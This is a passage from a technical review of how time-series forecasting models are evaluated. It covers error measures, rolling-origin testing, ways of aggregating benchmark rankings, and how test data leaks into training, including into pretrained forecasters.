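A forecaster therefore needs to know which measure will be used before choosing a number to report, as Tichy (2023) argues in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. A comparison can also be unfair if the models were trained on different errors. Hewamalage and colleagues have found papers that rank models by MAE but train their own network on absolute error and its competitors on squared error. The choice of measure may often have little effect, though. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite work by Koutsandreas and colleagues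 in which many measures agreed on the consistently best methods when the sample was large.

Choosing which days to score can distort any of these measures. In the example, a forecast of 1 is right on average, but it looks 9 too low on days when ten units sell and 1 too high on all other days. Tichy shows that grouping days by what happened creates this apparent bias even in a perfectly calibrated forecast, and tempts forecasters to exaggerate. He recommends grouping days by forecast instead. Average sales over all days with a forecast of 1 should then be close to 1. The problem is common in work on extreme weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* scores models on record-breaking events, but also reports errors over all events and, in one comparison, selects the cases by forecast.

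### Percentage errors and MASE

To compare series of different sizes, a forecaster has to divide the errors by something. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

$$\mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_t \frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is undefined when an actual value is zero and becomes very large when one is close to zero. It also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. A forecast that is 1 °C off at 2 °C has an error of 50%, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit has an error of about 5%. Even on positive data, MAPE favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% off, while one that is too high has no limit. On a seasonal series, a miss of 100 megawatts at a peak of 1,000 counts the same as a miss of 20 at a night-time low of 200.

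The "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 gives an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 gives 67%, so sMAPE penalises low forecasts more than high ones. When the actual value is zero, every forecast other than zero gets the maximum error of 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 1,000.

Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values. This avoids most divisions by zero, but it is misleading when the level of the series changes. If a series drops from 1,000 to 100 halfway through the horizon, the average is 550, so an error of 55 counts as 10% throughout, although it is 55% of the actual value after the drop. A strong trend causes the same problem.

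MASE divides by past forecast errors instead of by the values themselves:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|$$

Here $T$ is the length of the past record and $m$ the length of a season, so $a$ is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast over that record. The four errors of 1, 3, 2 and 2 average 2, so if $a$ is also 2, the MASE is 2/2 = 1. Occasional zeros cause no problems, and a trend affects $a$ as well as the forecast errors.

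A MASE of 1 means that the model's average error over the test period equals the seasonal naive forecast's average error over the training period, not over the test period. Hewamalage and colleagues show a series that changes abruptly at the forecast origin, where the model's MASE is above 1 even though the seasonal naive forecast would have done worse on the same dates. Long horizons also raise the MASE. For hourly data with a daily season, $a$ is the average error one day ahead, and it is hard to be that accurate 30 days ahead. If the training data are constant, $a$ is zero and the MASE is undefined.

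Dividing the model's MAE by the baseline's MAE on the same test dates solves the first two problems, because the same difficulties affect both forecasts. This ratio fails only when the baseline's MAE is close to zero, as when a product that sold nothing the day before the test also sells nothing throughout it.

### Scoring quantiles and distributions

A probabilistic forecast needs a different score. Shchur and colleagues use the quantile loss, the same loss that teaches a network to forecast quantiles, multiplied by 2. For the quantile at level $q$, it is

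$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if the forecast is too low}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if it is too high} \end{cases}$$

With a 90th-percentile forecast of 120 megawatts, the loss is 18 if demand is 130 and 2 if it is 110. At $q=0.5$ the loss equals the absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages this loss over all levels from 0 to 1. An equivalent formula uses $F(z)$, the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$:

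$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y\le z]$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. In the demand example, a forecast with the true probabilities gives a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 10, so $F$ is 0.9 everywhere between 0 and 10. Its CRPS is $0.1^2 \times 10 = 0.1$ on a day without sales and $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ on a day with ten sales, which averages to 0.9 over all days. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so always forecasting 0 scores 1.0 on average and always forecasting 1 scores 1.8. The true distribution has the lowest average score of the three, and the forecaster no longer has to choose between the mean and the median.

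The quantile loss and the CRPS are in the units of the data, so series with large values again dominate an average. Shchur and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the same $a$ as in the MASE, which brings back the MASE's problems with abrupt changes and constant records. They use nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%, as in TimesFM-3, so rare peaks have little effect on the score. Both scores also treat each step separately, so computing them week by week could not have revealed the harm done by shuffling DeepAR's sampled futures.

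### Testing from several dates

A test from a single forecast origin gives only one error per series for each step of the horizon. If the forecast window falls at Christmas, the test measures accuracy only for that period. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test at several cut-off dates. Each time, the model receives the data up to the cut-off and forecasts the next $H$ steps. The forecaster may refit the model at each cut-off, as is usual for ARIMA, or keep the same parameters and only supply the new values as input, which is more common for networks because retraining is slow. Scaling and any other calculations from the data must use only values up to the cut-off.

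*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tests its models over 359 days, with a new forecast origin every seven days. From each of the 48 origins, every model forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which gives 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per model. The study reports errors separately for the first day, the first week and all 30 days, because a model can forecast well over one of these periods and poorly over another.

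Like the training windows, the forecasts overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Successive 30-day periods share 23 days, and only 11 non-overlapping periods fit into the test period. All the forecast origins are also Sundays, so the next-day scores cover only Mondays. Spacing the origins eight days apart, for example, would have covered every day of the week.

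Rolling the origin can change which method looks best. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) forecast air pollution in the Spanish city of Elche. On a single split, boosted trees cut the error of the naive forecast by 23–30% at every horizon. With monthly origins, a seasonal ARIMA model beat them at every horizon. This result comes from one site, and such comparisons can mix the effect of testing from many origins with the effect of training on more recent data. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a larger study of the same pollutant, the single-split models do not train on the last quarter of the record before the test, while the rolling ones are refitted up to each origin. Because this difference alone could change the ranking, the study adds a single-split version without the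 gap.

Testing a model on more series does not replace testing it on more dates. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 forecast origins for datasets with fewer than ten series, but only one for those with more than 2,000, to keep the computation manageable. With one origin, all 30,490 series in the M5 retail data are tested on the same 28 days, and an unusual month would affect many of them at once.

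### Combining results over tasks

A benchmark such as fev-bench has many tasks, each with its own data, horizon and measure, and has to turn a table of errors into a ranking. One way is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. The **win rate** carries the same information in a more readable form. It is the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. With $M$ models,

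$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{average rank} - 1}{M-1}$$

so an average rank of 2 among five models is a win rate of 75%.

A win rate, like the average rank of TimesFM-3, hides the size of the differences. If model A has a 1% lower error than model B on nine tasks and twice B's error on the tenth, its win rate is 90%, though its error is 6% higher on average (by the geometric mean explained below). Ranks also depend on which other models are included. Suppose A comes first and B second on two tasks, and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two more models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67. B then has the better average rank, although the forecasts of both models are unchanged.

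The **skill score** keeps the sizes. It divides the model's error $E_r$ on each task $r$ by the error $B_r$ of a fixed baseline and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all $R$ tasks:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

A model with half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another has error ratios of 1/2 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, so the skill score is 0. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which would make the model look 25% worse than the baseline. Swapping the model and the baseline gives ratios of 2 and 1/2, which have the same arithmetic mean, so the baseline would also look 25% worse than the model. With the geometric mean, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking.

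One tiny error can outweigh many poor results in the skill score. A model whose error is 1% of the baseline's on one task and 50% higher than the baseline's on nine others still has a skill score of 9%. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100, which prevents only the most extreme cases. They also report win rates, which can rank models very differently. On fev-bench, automatic exponential smoothing has a higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast (33% against 20%) but a skill score of −27%.

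Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested how evaluation choices affect the ranking of forecasting methods on data from an online marketplace. They kept the data, methods, horizon and test period fixed and changed one evaluation choice at a time. These changes alone changed which method ranked first.

### Bootstrap intervals

A model may also lead because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it. Shchur and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement from the benchmark's 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the win rate or skill score for a pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw uses the same tasks for both models, so a hard task does not count against only one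 of them.

If one model beats another on 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to call it better. If it wins 12 of 20 tasks, the interval widens to roughly 40% to 80%.

The bootstrap treats tasks as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow when tasks are related. Four of the tasks in fev-bench use data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, sampled hourly, daily, weekly and monthly. A model that forecasts one of them well probably forecasts the others well too. Resampling whole data sources instead of single tasks would be safer. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

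### The long-horizon protocol

Most of the architectures in this field made their name on a much older benchmark. According to *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025), the Informer paper introduced its training and evaluation procedure in 2021, and the paper on Autoformer then added data from weather, health and finance. The usual version has nine datasets and four horizons, or 36 tasks. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists their sizes and splits, from which the last two columns below follow:

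| Dataset | Channels | Interval | Steps | Longest horizon | Separate horizons of that length in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 30 days | 4 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 7.5 days | 16 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 5 days | 14 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 30 days | 7 |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 30 days | 4 |
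| Exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,587 | 720 trading days | 2 |
| Influenza | 7 | 1 week | 966 | 60 weeks | 3 |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Split each record in time order: 12, 4 and 4 months for the four ETT datasets, and 70%, 10% and 20% for the rest.
2. Standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both from the training period.
3. Train a separate model for each horizon: 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24, 36, 48 and 60 for influenza.
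4. Forecast from every possible origin in the test period without refitting, and average the squared and absolute errors over all origins, steps and channels.

Papers long fixed the lookback at 96 steps (36 for influenza), but some recent ones tune it. *Dual-Context Analog Retrieval for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) tunes it over 96, 336 and 512 steps but otherwise largely follows the protocol on eight datasets.

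The protocol rolls the forecast origin forward one step at a time, so consecutive test windows overlap. At a horizon of 720 steps, the 2,161 test windows for ETTh1 cover only four non-overlapping months, and the exchange-rate test set has room for only two non-overlapping horizons. The nine datasets also don't come from nine separate sources, because ETTh1 and ETTm1 are readings from the same electrical transformer at two sampling rates, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 are readings from another.

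The standardised MSE is hard to interpret. A model that always predicts the channel's mean would score about 1, provided that the test period resembles the training period. That score is very easy to beat on a series that drifts slowly. On the exchange rates, the naive forecast has an MSE of only 0.078 at a horizon of 96, which would look impressive for a network.

### Missing baselines

That figure comes from Hewamalage and colleagues, who mainly criticize papers using this protocol for leaving out the baselines that matter. Autoformer's published error on the same task is 0.197, two and a half times that of the naive forecast. At a horizon of 720, Autoformer's error is 1.447 and the naive forecast's is 0.817. A later network, FiLM, has a published error of 0.727 at that horizon, which would beat the naive forecast. But when Hewamalage and colleagues ran FiLM's published code five times,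 they got errors between 1.10 and 1.49, even though each run was already an average over five random starts.

Their second example is Informer, whose authors compared it with an ARIMA model that had no seasonal terms, on hourly data with obvious daily cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues added the cycles to ARIMA as sine and cosine terms and repeated the single-channel forecasts at the longest horizons:

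| Dataset and horizon | ARIMA without cycles | Better of two Informer versions | ARIMA with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.659 | 0.257 | **0.140** |
| Electricity, 960 steps | 1.370 | 0.582 | **0.433** |

They conclude that when the original set-up is flawed, every paper that adopts it for comparability has the same flaw. These examples are old, and later networks are more accurate than Informer. The objection still applies to any results table without a seasonal baseline, but adding a row for that baseline would answer it.

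### Whether a lower average error is progress

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object that a "metric monoculture" has made small reductions in average MSE and MAE the goal of the research, and they ask what has really improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. On ETTh1, a difference that small may come only from the choice of random start. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching* trained its own model from three random starts, and the average MSE over the four horizons had a standard deviation of 0.0034. On the electricity data the standard deviation was only 0.0001, so a difference of 0.003 there would far exceed the noise from random starts.

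One proposal is to judge forecasts by their accuracy, by whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and by how useful they are for decisions. Under this proposal, papers would also show how errors vary between test windows. For example, plots of DLinear's forecasts of an electrical transformer's oil temperature look very different for the best window, the worst one and one close to the average.

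They argue, unconvincingly, that a model which deliberately smooths over isolated outliers will have a higher MSE even if it captures the series better. If the outliers are unpredictable, other models can't match them either, and trying to will add errors, so smoothing already lowers the MSE. Their point about decisions is stronger. A grid operator may care mostly about the daily peak, and Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of the M5 data in which simple methods could beat sophisticated ones when the goal was to manage stock.

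The fixed horizons have the same weakness. *It's TIME* (2026) criticises benchmarks that apply one set of horizons to every dataset, whatever the forecasts are for. A horizon of 96 steps is 16 hours for the weather data and four days for electricity, and few people need exchange-rate forecasts 720 trading days ahead. Shchur and colleagues instead choose one realistic horizon for most datasets, such as 168 hours for energy demand. They also avoid testing the same data at several horizons, since the results are closely related and add little information.

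### The case for a shared protocol

Papers should still use shared tests. Early deep-learning papers used small collections of data that varied from study to study, so readers could not compare their results, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that standardisation helped. *Position* (2026) describes the same problem among pretrained forecasters, where incompatible settings led to TSFM-Bench, which fixes the splits, data loading and normalisation.

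Two groups can use the same data and still report results that aren't comparable, because they chose different cut-off dates, measures or ways of averaging. Shchur and colleagues point out that even an update to pandas, a common data library, can change the season length that a program infers from the timestamps, and therefore the MASE. So they publish their evaluation code as well as the data, and include the full task definition with each result.

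A shared protocol also makes mistakes easier to expose. The Autoformer paper used a public dataset with a known split, scaling and error measure, so Hewamalage and colleagues could test the naive forecast in exactly the same way.

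## How test data leaks into training

Leakage occurs when training or model selection uses information that would not be available when the forecast is made, such as data from the test period. It lowers the test error, so the model looks better in the test than it will be in use, even if the protocol and error measure are sound. The cause is often a single misplaced line of code. Leakage is harder to spot with pretrained forecasters because few users know exactly what data the network was trained on.

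### Windows made before the split

The ten-hour record in the first section gave five examples with a lookback of 4 and a horizon of 2. Suppose a forecaster makes these windows before splitting the data, then trains on examples 1–3 and tests on 4 and 5. The target is hours 7–8 in example 3 and hours 8–9 in example 4, so the network has already trained on the hour 8 value it is tested on.

Splitting an ordered list of windows in two always leaks test data into training when the horizon $H$ is longer than one step, because the targets of the last $H-1$ training windows extend into the test period. Choosing the cut-off date first and dropping every training window whose target extends past it prevents this. Test windows can still take their inputs from before the cut-off. Some programs instead build the windows separately within each period, which is also safe, but with a lookback of 336 hours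 it loses the first two weeks of test forecasts.

This leak is usually small. At a horizon of 96 steps, it affects 95 training windows out of several thousand, and at a horizon of one step it affects none.

### Random cross-validation

Ten-fold cross-validation divides the examples into ten groups, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the other nine. If the examples are windows of a time series and are assigned to folds at random, the training set has a 99% chance of containing at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours, which are near copies of it.

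A network that has only memorised its training windows can therefore do very well on such a test, but may do far worse than the naive forecast on new data, as Andreoletti showed.

The usual fix is to split the data in time order or, better, to use rolling-origin evaluation. If the record is too short for that, the folds can be unbroken blocks of time, with a gap on each side of the test block as long as the lookback and horizon combined. The model still trains on data from after the test block, which is a problem if the series changes over time.

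Christoph Bergmeir and colleagues showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation with random folds is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. But a network that misses part of the pattern produces correlated errors, and multi-step forecasts have correlated errors even when the model is right.

### An experiment with daily temperatures

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tried to measure the harm from making windows before splitting the data. They trained an LSTM with 64 units on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017, in 480 runs. In the leaky version they made the windows first and then divided them, while in the clean version they divided the record first and made windows within each part. The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error was in the leaky version.

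| Lookback | Days ahead | 80/20 split in time order | 70/10/20 split in time order | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 7 days | 1 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 days | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 10 days | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 days | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | **20.5%** |

The simple splits show little effect because they hardly leak. In one-day-ahead forecasts, the "leaky" version has no leak, since every training target comes before the first test target and a real forecaster would already know it. The differences in those rows must come from random initialization and from slightly different test days, because the clean version omits the first days of the test period.

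The ten-fold figures are harder to explain. The folds were unbroken blocks in time order, and both versions trained on later data whenever they tested on an earlier block, so the clean version doesn't simulate real forecasting either. The two versions differ only at the edges of the blocks, where some of the leaky version's training windows include test days among their inputs. With a lookback of 10 and a forecast three days ahead, this applies to about 12 of the 1,305 training windows, and none of them has a test value as its target. These 12 windows seem unlikely to have reduced the error from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees.

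The clean version may instead have done unusually badly. If the program removed the test block and joined the days on either side before making windows, about 12 training windows would have had inputs from one season and a target nearly five months later. The two-day result is also unreliable. The standard deviation was 0.47 for the clean runs and 0.01 for the leaky ones, and the leaky error was lower two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86). Albelali and Ahmed also conclude that short lookbacks make leakage worse, but in their ten-fold results the seven-day lookback has a larger gap than the three-day one.

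Their preliminary runs are better evidence about random splitting. After 50 passes through the data, the ten-fold cross-validation error was 1.67 with random splits and 1.85 with splits in time order. Both methods test on every day, so an easier test period can't explain the 10% gap. The runs covered one temperature series, forecast one day ahead. Leakage should be greater at longer horizons, because neighbouring windows then share targets as well as inputs.

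### Scaling and smoothing with the whole record

Suppose demand ranges from 0 to 100 in the training period and reaches 150 in the test period. If a forecaster scales the whole record to the range from 0 to 1, the highest training value becomes 0.67. A network whose output can't exceed 1 can then predict demand up to 150, which is exactly the future peak. If the forecaster scales by the training period alone, the same network can't predict above 100, so it misses the peak, as it would have in practice.

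The same mistake can be harmless in other models. An ordinary linear regression gives identical forecasts whatever scaling constants the forecaster uses, because its weights adjust. There is still no reason to allow the mistake, since calculating the constants from the training period takes no extra work.

Smoothing is far more dangerous. Take a series $y_t$ of pure noise, which nobody can forecast, and smooth it with a three-step moving average centred on each value:

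$$s_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3}$$

The smoothed value at time $t$ already contains the next value. A linear regression that receives both the raw and the smoothed series can recover it exactly:

$$y_{t+1} = 3s_t - y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Leakage can make a model appear to forecast pure noise without error. Splitting the whole record into slow and fast components before training causes leakage, and so does filling a gap by interpolating between the values on either side. Recalculating everything at each forecast origin, using only the values up to that point, prevents this. DLinear avoids the problem because it calculates its moving average within the lookback window.

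### Covariates nobody knows yet, and figures that change later

A model may also receive a covariate that is in the historical file but would not be available at the forecast origin. Suppose a demand model has a typical error of 10 megawatts when it receives tomorrow's actual temperature, and each degree changes demand by 5 megawatts. In real use, the model would have only a temperature forecast. If that forecast is typically off by 2 degrees, it adds an independent error of 10 megawatts and raises the total to $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} \approx 14$ megawatts.

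The fix is to train and test the model with the weather forecasts that were issued at the time. If nobody kept them, the model should use temperature only up to the forecast origin. Testing with the actual weather is valid for a different question, such as how a river responds to a given amount of rain, but the resulting error is not a forecast error.

Leaks from later revisions are easier to overlook because the timestamps look right. Suppose clinics report influenza cases late, so a week's count first appears as 60 and rises to 100 over the following month. A file downloaded a year later contains only the final count of 100. In a test on that file, the naive forecast starts from 100, but in real use it would have started from 60. A network trained on the final figures has the same problem with its most recent inputs, which are usually the most important.

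To avoid this, a forecaster has to save every version of the data with its publication date and give the model the version that was available at each forecast origin. *TS-Arena* (2026), which presents a live benchmark for energy forecasts, describes such an archive, which researchers can use to reconstruct the data available to a model at any past moment.

### Choosing a model on the test period

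Using test error to choose between models makes the chosen model look better than it is, even if no test value enters the training data. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good variants of a network, and chance moves each one's measured error up or down by about 2%, independently of the others. The variant with the lowest measured error will look about 3.7% better than it is. Using the test error to choose the lookback, the random initialization or when to stop training has the same effect.

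Researchers can avoid this leak by making all such choices on the validation period and using the test period only once. Selection across a whole field is harder to fix. Researchers have compared new designs on the same electricity-transformer data since 2021, and a design that happened to do badly on it was less likely to be published. New test data can correct for this selection, which a single paper can't do however carefully it uses the old data.

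### When the training collection contains the test series

A pretrained forecaster may have trained on the same series that a benchmark uses to test it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train or fine-tune any model. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand on which Chronos and TimesFM were tested zero-shot. Even if each team kept its own test data out of training, nobody can compare all four models fairly on that dataset.

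In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) assembled a test collection of 23 datasets and a separate training collection that doesn't overlap with it. They retrained Moirai, a pretrained forecaster from Salesforce, on the new training collection and compared it with the original version, which had trained on some of the test datasets. The original version's training data had a 0.1% overlap with the test data, and its error on long horizons was 29 percentage points lower on average than the retrained version's.

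The errors are percentage errors divided by those of the seasonal naive forecast, so 29 points means a difference of 0.29 in this ratio. These are the results for long horizons, with the original model first and the retrained one second:

| Dataset | Small model | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | 0.71 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
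| Shenzhen taxis, every 15 minutes | 2.12 / 2.30 | 2.16 / 2.42 | 2.14 / 2.24 |

The original was better in all nine comparisons, but the average difference of 29 points is a poor summary because it depends heavily on the large model on M_DENSE. The retrained version of that model did far worse than the two smaller retrained models, so the gap of 1.20 may reflect a failure that had little to do with leakage. The median of the nine differences is 0.20. The average also includes three further comparisons, labelled as hourly Seattle traffic, that repeat M_DENSE results for a shorter horizon and contradict the Seattle figures elsewhere in the paper, but leaving them out hardly changes it. Measured by the CRPS, the original's average ratio was 0.35, about a fifth lower than the retrained model's 0.44.

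The 0.1% seems to be the overlapping data's share of Moirai's original training data, although Aksu and colleagues don't give the figure in their account of the experiment. The traffic and taxi datasets alone hold 38 million values, about 0.14% of the roughly 27 billion that TS-Arena reports for the training data. They make up about 24% of the test collection's 158 million values, so the 0.1% can't be the overlapping share of that collection.

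Some of the gain may come from the original model's training on earlier data from the same sensors rather than from memorised answers. That gain is legitimate if a forecaster is allowed to adapt the model to those sensors. On daily M_DENSE data, the original did worse than the retrained model in all three sizes. The clearest sign of memorisation is the effect of size, since a larger network can store more of what it has trained on. At the middle horizon on the five-minute Seattle data, training on the test data lowered the small model's error only from 0.77 to 0.75, but lowered the large model's from 0.85 to 0.33.

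Aksu and colleagues name TimesFM, Chronos and the original Moirai as pretrained forecasters that had trained on some of GIFT-Eval's test data. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) states that every pretrained forecaster assessed on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2.0 had done so, but this claim is too broad. Aksu and colleagues also tested VisionTS, which reuses a network pretrained on images, and Salesforce advertised Moirai 2.0 as the best of the models on the leaderboard that do not leak test data, which implies there were others. According to TS-Arena, Moirai 2.0 trained on GIFT-Eval's training collection plus additional data.

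### Leakage through related series

Even when the test series is removed from the training collection, information about it can leak in through related series from the same dates. Bus and metro use rise and fall together, so a network that has trained on this year's bus data has learned something about this year's metro data. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which two versions of a model forecast metro use without having trained on it. The mean absolute error was 439 when the bus, road and train series in the training data ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it.

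Nearly all the training series in the Madrid experiment were closely related to the target, which is unusual. Meyer and colleagues therefore trained a small Transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and tested it on an eighth index, the S&P 500, during 2020. In one version of the model, the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, before the pandemic crash. In the other, it ran to December 2020. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that date the two were equally accurate.

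This is reasonable evidence that a diluted leak can matter, but all ten runs concern the same crash. The two versions also used different settings, which Meyer and colleagues tuned on different validation periods. Nobody has yet measured the effect in a large pretrained forecaster. Such a model has more capacity to store the shape of a particular crisis, but its training data contain many more series unrelated to the test.

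Test data can also leak into training when the same record is available at two sampling rates. Some developers treat the hourly and daily versions as separate datasets, so they may train on one and test on the other. Meyer and colleagues rightly object because anyone with the hourly values can calculate the daily ones.

### Finding memorised series

Dataset names don't reliably show whether training and test data overlap. "Elecdemand" in the Monash archive is part of the Australian electricity data with the values divided by 1,000, and another electricity dataset has at least three names. Chronos was trained on solar power data from all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals. The solar test data in GIFT-Eval covers only Alabama, at intervals from ten minutes to a week, and comes from a different repository. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the connection and excluded the solar data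 as a precaution.

A search therefore has to compare the values themselves. Correlation is useful because it doesn't change when someone divides a series by 1,000. The five-minute data first have to be averaged to ten minutes, and the comparison has to allow for different start dates and filled gaps. The comparison is impossible when a developer keeps the training data secret.

Suspicious results offer a second clue. Meyer and colleagues examined a benchmark that had accidentally included three datasets from the training collections of some of its models. On those three, the leading models' advantage in squared error over the best model without the overlap was between 47% and 184%. On the other datasets, the best pretrained forecaster led by only 0.3% to 14%. (Meyer and colleagues describe the first range as a reduction in error, but no error can fall by more than 100%, so the competitors'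 errors were presumably that much higher.)

A model may have a large lead on a few datasets because it memorised them or because it suits those series. A stricter check is to test it on the same series after its release date. Memorised values can't help after that date, so if the model's lead over the seasonal naive forecast collapses, that is a strong warning sign of memorisation. The lead can also collapse because the series became harder to forecast, so the check should cover many series and include, for comparison, a network that never trained on them.

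### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is for developers to disclose which benchmark data their models were trained on. In fev-bench, if a pretrained forecaster has trained on a task's data, Shchur and colleagues replace its score on that task with a reference model's score. This keeps old datasets in use and lets developers train on any data. But it depends on developers knowing and reporting every overlap, and the forecaster's overall score then includes results from another model.

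Suppose the reference model has 0.6 times the baseline's error on every task, and the benchmark replaces four out of every ten of a model's scores with the reference model's. A strong model with a ratio of 0.5 then gets a skill score of 46% instead of 50%, while a weak one with a ratio of 0.7 gets 34% instead of 30%. Replacement moves both scores towards the reference model's 40%, which hides part of the difference between the two models. It also doesn't address leakage through related series.

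Training only on GIFT-Eval's separate training collection gives a cleaner comparison, because the model's training data is known. Few developers will accept this restriction for their best model, because they would have to give up other data, and training on a large and varied collection is much of the reason for pretraining.

Fresh datasets avoid this restriction. Goktas and colleagues assembled 73 datasets that they did not find in any open model's training data, and *It's TIME* introduces a collection, TIME, that also relies on new datasets. Finding and checking such data is laborious, and once the data are public, the next model can train on them. TimesFM-3 came out after TIME, so its results on TIME count as zero-shot only if Google kept those series out of its training data. New datasets can also cover old dates, in which case related series in the training data may still leak information.

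Only forecasts made before the outcome exists rule out both kinds of leakage. In each round on TS-Arena, models receive the latest 1,000 values of a series and must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, within 15 minutes or an hour depending on the series. The platform scores the forecasts once the whole horizon has passed. Impermanent, another live benchmark, follows the same principle. Forecasting before the outcome exists requires knowing exactly when each value becomes public. Day-ahead electricity prices, which TS-Arena includes, are set at auction the day before delivery, so a fair forecast has to start after the last auctioned price.

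The published TS-Arena scores for 2025 are a weaker version of this test because nobody registered the forecasts in advance. The scores come from a later re-run of the year, in which each pretrained forecaster took part only from its release date, so its training data could not contain the answers. Chronos-Bolt, released in November 2024, took part all year and had an average MASE of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for the seasonal naive forecast. At least on energy data, then, a pretrained forecaster can beat that baseline without leakage.

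Live testing is slow and narrow. A three-day forecast takes three days to score, a yearly one takes a year, and a new model starts with no record. *TS-Arena* covers only 186 energy series, without covariates, and leaves out power from coal and gas because its long stretches of zero output depend on information the models don't receive. Its uncertainty intervals come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they don't show how the ranking might change in a year with different weather. Live testing also doesn't prevent selection bias, because a developer can enter 20 variants and, after a year, advertise the one that came out ahead partly by luck.

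*Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman) recommends that anyone who needs a model for only one business run rolling-origin tests on that business's own data instead of relying on a leaderboard. A company's private sales records are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and using only dates after the model's release also excludes leakage through related public series. However, this makes the test period short, and outsiders can't check the results because the data is private.

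## Why published rankings of architectures disagree

Two careful studies can rank the same architectures differently even if no test data has leaked into training. The paper that introduced TimeMixer ranked it ahead of PatchTST and iTransformer throughout. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that the three did about equally well after each was tuned.

Published rankings disagree partly because researchers often train only their new network and copy the error figures for older networks from earlier papers. For example, *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) took its long-horizon figures for six rival networks from the paper on one of them, SRSNet. Copying saves a lot of computing, and the long-horizon protocol fixes the data splits and the error measure. But the protocol doesn't fix the tuning or the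 inputs, and differences in either can produce a lead of a few percent.

### Tuned and untuned networks

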